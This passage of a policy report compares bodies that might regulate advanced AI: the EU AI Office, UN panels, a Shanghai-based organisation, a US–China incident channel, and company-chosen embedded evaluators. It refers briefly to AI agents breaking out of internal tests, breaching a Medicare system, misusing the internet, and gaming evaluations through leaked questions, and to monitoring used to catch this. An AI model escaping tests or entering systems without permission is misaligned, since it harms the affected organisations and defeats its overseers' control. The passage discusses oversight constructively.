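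Australia intends to go further, with fines and possibly a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models. It also expects to give some protection to companies that report promptly, since a company might otherwise save money by concealing a breach. Suppose a company expects a $1 million fine if it reports a breach, and believes there is a one in ten chance that anyone would otherwise discover it. If the fine for a concealed breach is $5 million, silence costs the company only $500,000 on average. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine for concealment exceeded $10 million. Lowering the fine for reported breaches has the same effect, but waiving it altogether would give companies less reason to prevent breaches.

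The members would also have to coordinate these penalties. A company that owes a report to ten governments will consider how the harshest one might respond before it tells any of them, so if one member punishes honest reports severely, the other nine may also learn less.

### Are evaluations a strong enough basis?

All of this assumes that governments can rely on the institutes' tests. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Under the radar?* that they often could not. Evaluations could be useful, but they could not establish by themselves that a model was safe. They measured a model in the laboratory, whereas the harm it does depends on who uses it and for what. Developers could train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. The field also lacked agreed methods, so a good result might reflect the test more than the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted governments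 to treat evaluation as one part of a wider system of regulation.

Supporters of the Network accepted much of this. Adan and colleagues wrote the same year that existing methods could not assess whether an AI system might act on its own in unexpected ways. This fairly describes what happened in Australia two years later.

Evaluators have since dealt with some of these criticisms. The Network's members now test agents as well as models that answer questions, and their 2026 guidance covers leaked questions and cheating. These changes mostly make the measurements more accurate. The members still haven't agreed on how to estimate the likelihood of harm from a test score, which was the main criticism.

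A better reply may be that overseers need not rely on tests alone. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, which no evaluation had revealed, by searching the records of billions of training and test runs for things its agents had done. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case. According to KBC, OpenAI now also monitors its models during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one misuses the internet, and this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

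Records like these avoid part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection, because they show what a system did rather than what it might do. They can't reveal a danger that has not yet appeared, so governments would still want tests for weapons and cyberattacks. For now, the companies keep the records, choose what to search for and announce the results. If a law gave the institutes the right to see a random sample of the records, they could search it to check the companies' announcements.

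## Which other bodies might become the regulator instead?

Other bodies already have some of what the Network lacks. The European Commission can fine AI developers, and every government can take part in the UN's talks on AI. China has founded an intergovernmental organisation by formal agreement, and the evaluation non-profit METR has staff working inside Anthropic. A worldwide regulator would need to combine legal authority over developers, access to their models, the skill to test them, and a membership that includes the countries where the developers work.

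### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the only candidate that already has power to compel developers. It has been a member since the Network launched, but its powers come from the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

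The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Some requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

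On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) calls recall the Act's strongest tool and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with particular incidents.

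Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, apart from tests under real conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply to models that broke out of internal tests. The Commission thinks it can apply if a model escapes and the escape affects the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules leave people unprotected during testing. If the model in the Medicare breach had broken into a European ministry instead, the AI Office might have had to show that the Act applied before it could respond.

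The office also has only about 125 staff for the job, and Benifei wants many more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 scientists helps the Commission make judgements, but it doesn't replace engineers who run tests every day.

Access may be a harder problem than staffing. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's model Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official told reporters that this could happen again. The British institute, which has no legal powers, got access much sooner. Legal powers over a company are little use when its own government forbids it to hand over the model. The delay doesn't prove that the Commission's new powers fail, though, because it began before the Commission could enforce the Act.

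In a limited sense, the EU is already an international regulator. Its 27 member states have given a common body the power to make binding rules for any developer that wants to sell in Europe, wherever it is based. Other countries have no say in the rules, although they benefit when a developer makes a model safer for all its customers. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wants to use the EU's position to shape regulation elsewhere, and has proposed talks with the leading companies on how to "pace" AI's growth. The EU passed the AI Act before the Network first met, so its powers did not grow out of joint testing.

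### The United Nations

Only the UN includes nearly every government. Its General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, chosen from over 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government an equal seat and met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

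The panel had published a preliminary report a few days earlier, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

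The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, so it depends on what others have measured and published. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Dialogue, told UN News that the leading developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China, according to allAfrica. If either refused to follow the UN's advice, the other members would have no leading developers of their own to regulate.

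A regulator may not be UN members' top priority. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN body that follows its members' wishes might therefore spend more effort on helping poorer countries use AI than on restraining the companies that make it.

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI, proposes linking the Network's work with the panel's, so that more of the world helps decide what to measure and how (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). The panel would get measurements it cannot make, and the institutes would hear from countries outside the Network's ten members. The link would make the results more legitimate, but it wouldn't give either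 body power over a developer.

### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Network has neither a founding agreement between states nor a permanent seat.

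The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among them. The United States has not joined. None of the founders named in press coverage belongs to the Network, though the coverage leaves many of the African and Asian countries unnamed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). However, the organisation is not part of the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

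So far the organisation offers help more than rules. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and at the same conference he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The founding agreement commits members to cooperate so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", which is too general for developers to use as a rule. China could open its leading developers' models to the organisation's experts, but it already regulates those companies at home and has no obvious need for an international body to do so.

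Its members might later agree on their own technical standards without the institutes. A developer selling in both Brazil and Japan could then face two sets of tests, the duplication that the Network was supposed to prevent. Britain will meet some of these countries anyway, because China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia all belong to the G20, where Burnham wants agreement on his Manchester Compact.

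### Washington and Beijing

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a deal between those two governments could matter more than one among all the others. On 25 September 2026, after Trump had received Xi in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed this a day later in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statement matches the American text except that it uses "AI" where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence".

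InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

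In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that to set up the channel, both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Finally, they would need technical staff to run the channel, and Triolo suggests that these might work in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in the other country without permission.

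This happened to Australia. If the channel works as Triolo describes, the United States will have a procedure for warning China about a runaway American agent but no such arrangement with its fellow members of the Network. The American centre would be a natural place for the staff, but neither government has announced a role for it. The exchange on testing would also cover the Network's own subject, and would be between the United States, the Network's most important member, and China, whose absence limits the Network most.

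Few people expect the dialogue to produce common rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have come close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the two governments changed their minds, they could impose limits on most of the world's leading developers on their own. Other countries would gain some protection from such a deal but have no vote on its terms.

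### Auditors whom the companies choose

On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It fills a single page and has four parts, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

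- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the companies promise to meet regularly and agree privately on standards and best practices, which the Network does publicly. The accord does not appoint a government auditor or set a common testing method. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors.

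Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. He said in October that the force had set out a protocol to ensure the companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). But as of early November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

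Two weeks before they signed the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had each gone further than it did by promising to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

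METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that the company can redact narrowly defined passages, and that METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and at the lowest an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at that level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

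OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

This route gives outsiders deeper access than any government institute is publicly known to have, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Anthropic also pays one of them, Accenture, directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Some developers,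 including all the Chinese ones, haven't signed the accord.

The institutes aren't formally involved in any of this. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that the institutes can still use government secrets and don't depend on the companies for money.

### Could the institutes test while another body decides?

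Since these bodies have different strengths, governments could divide the work between them. Suppose the British institute finds that a new American model gives an amateur real help in making a weapon. It could pass the finding to the AI Office, which could demand the developer's test records, run an evaluation if the records left doubts, and then restrict the model throughout the EU. This would not require a new treaty. The institute's findings might also be easier to trust, because it would have no decision of its own to defend.

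The weakness in using the institutes' findings for European enforcement is that developers give the institutes access voluntarily. A developer lets the British institute see unreleased models because the institute cannot punish it. If British findings led to European fines, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to show the institute less. The institute may also have promised the developer confidentiality. The American centre's evidence would matter most, but the centre is unlikely to supply it to a European investigation because it has orders to resist foreign regulation.

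The division works better if the testers can use the regulator's legal right of access. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If it appointed specialists from the French or British institute, a developer that refused them access would be refusing the Commission and could be fined. The AI Office would get more testers, and the institutes would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for that evaluation. They would have to use the Commission's methods or agree on common ones beforehand, because a developer fined over a test score would probably challenge the fine in court. The Network's guidance would help them prepare for this, but the result would be a stronger European regulator rather than an international one belonging to all ten members.

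The other candidates would be weaker starting points for a regulator than the AI safety institutes. The UN could give test results a wider audience, and the US–China channel could carry urgent warnings, but neither can currently order a developer to do anything. METR's staff may know more about Anthropic's models than any government does. If they found something alarming, they could publish it, but governments would still have to decide whether to act.

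The table compares the candidates in late 2026.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Technical skill | Membership | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | None of its own | High in the UK's institute, uneven elsewhere | Nine countries and the EU; not China or India | Voluntary, through individual members; the AI Office also has legal powers |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, restrict or recall models, and fine providers | About 125 staff, 36 of them in the evaluation unit in July | 27 EU states; the law also covers foreign companies that sell there | A legal right, disputed for models still in testing and vulnerable to US export controls |
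| UN panel and Dialogue | None | 40 scientists, who review research and do not test models | Open to all UN members | None of their own |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement, but no known powers over developers | Not yet clear | 29 founders, including China and Russia; not the US | None known |
| US–China dialogue and channel | None over companies; each government keeps its own powers | Could draw on both countries' experts | Two countries, home to most leading developers | None of its own |
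| White House accord and embedded evaluators | None; companies can withdraw | High at specialists such as METR | Six American companies | Very deep for METR at Anthropic, on the company's terms |
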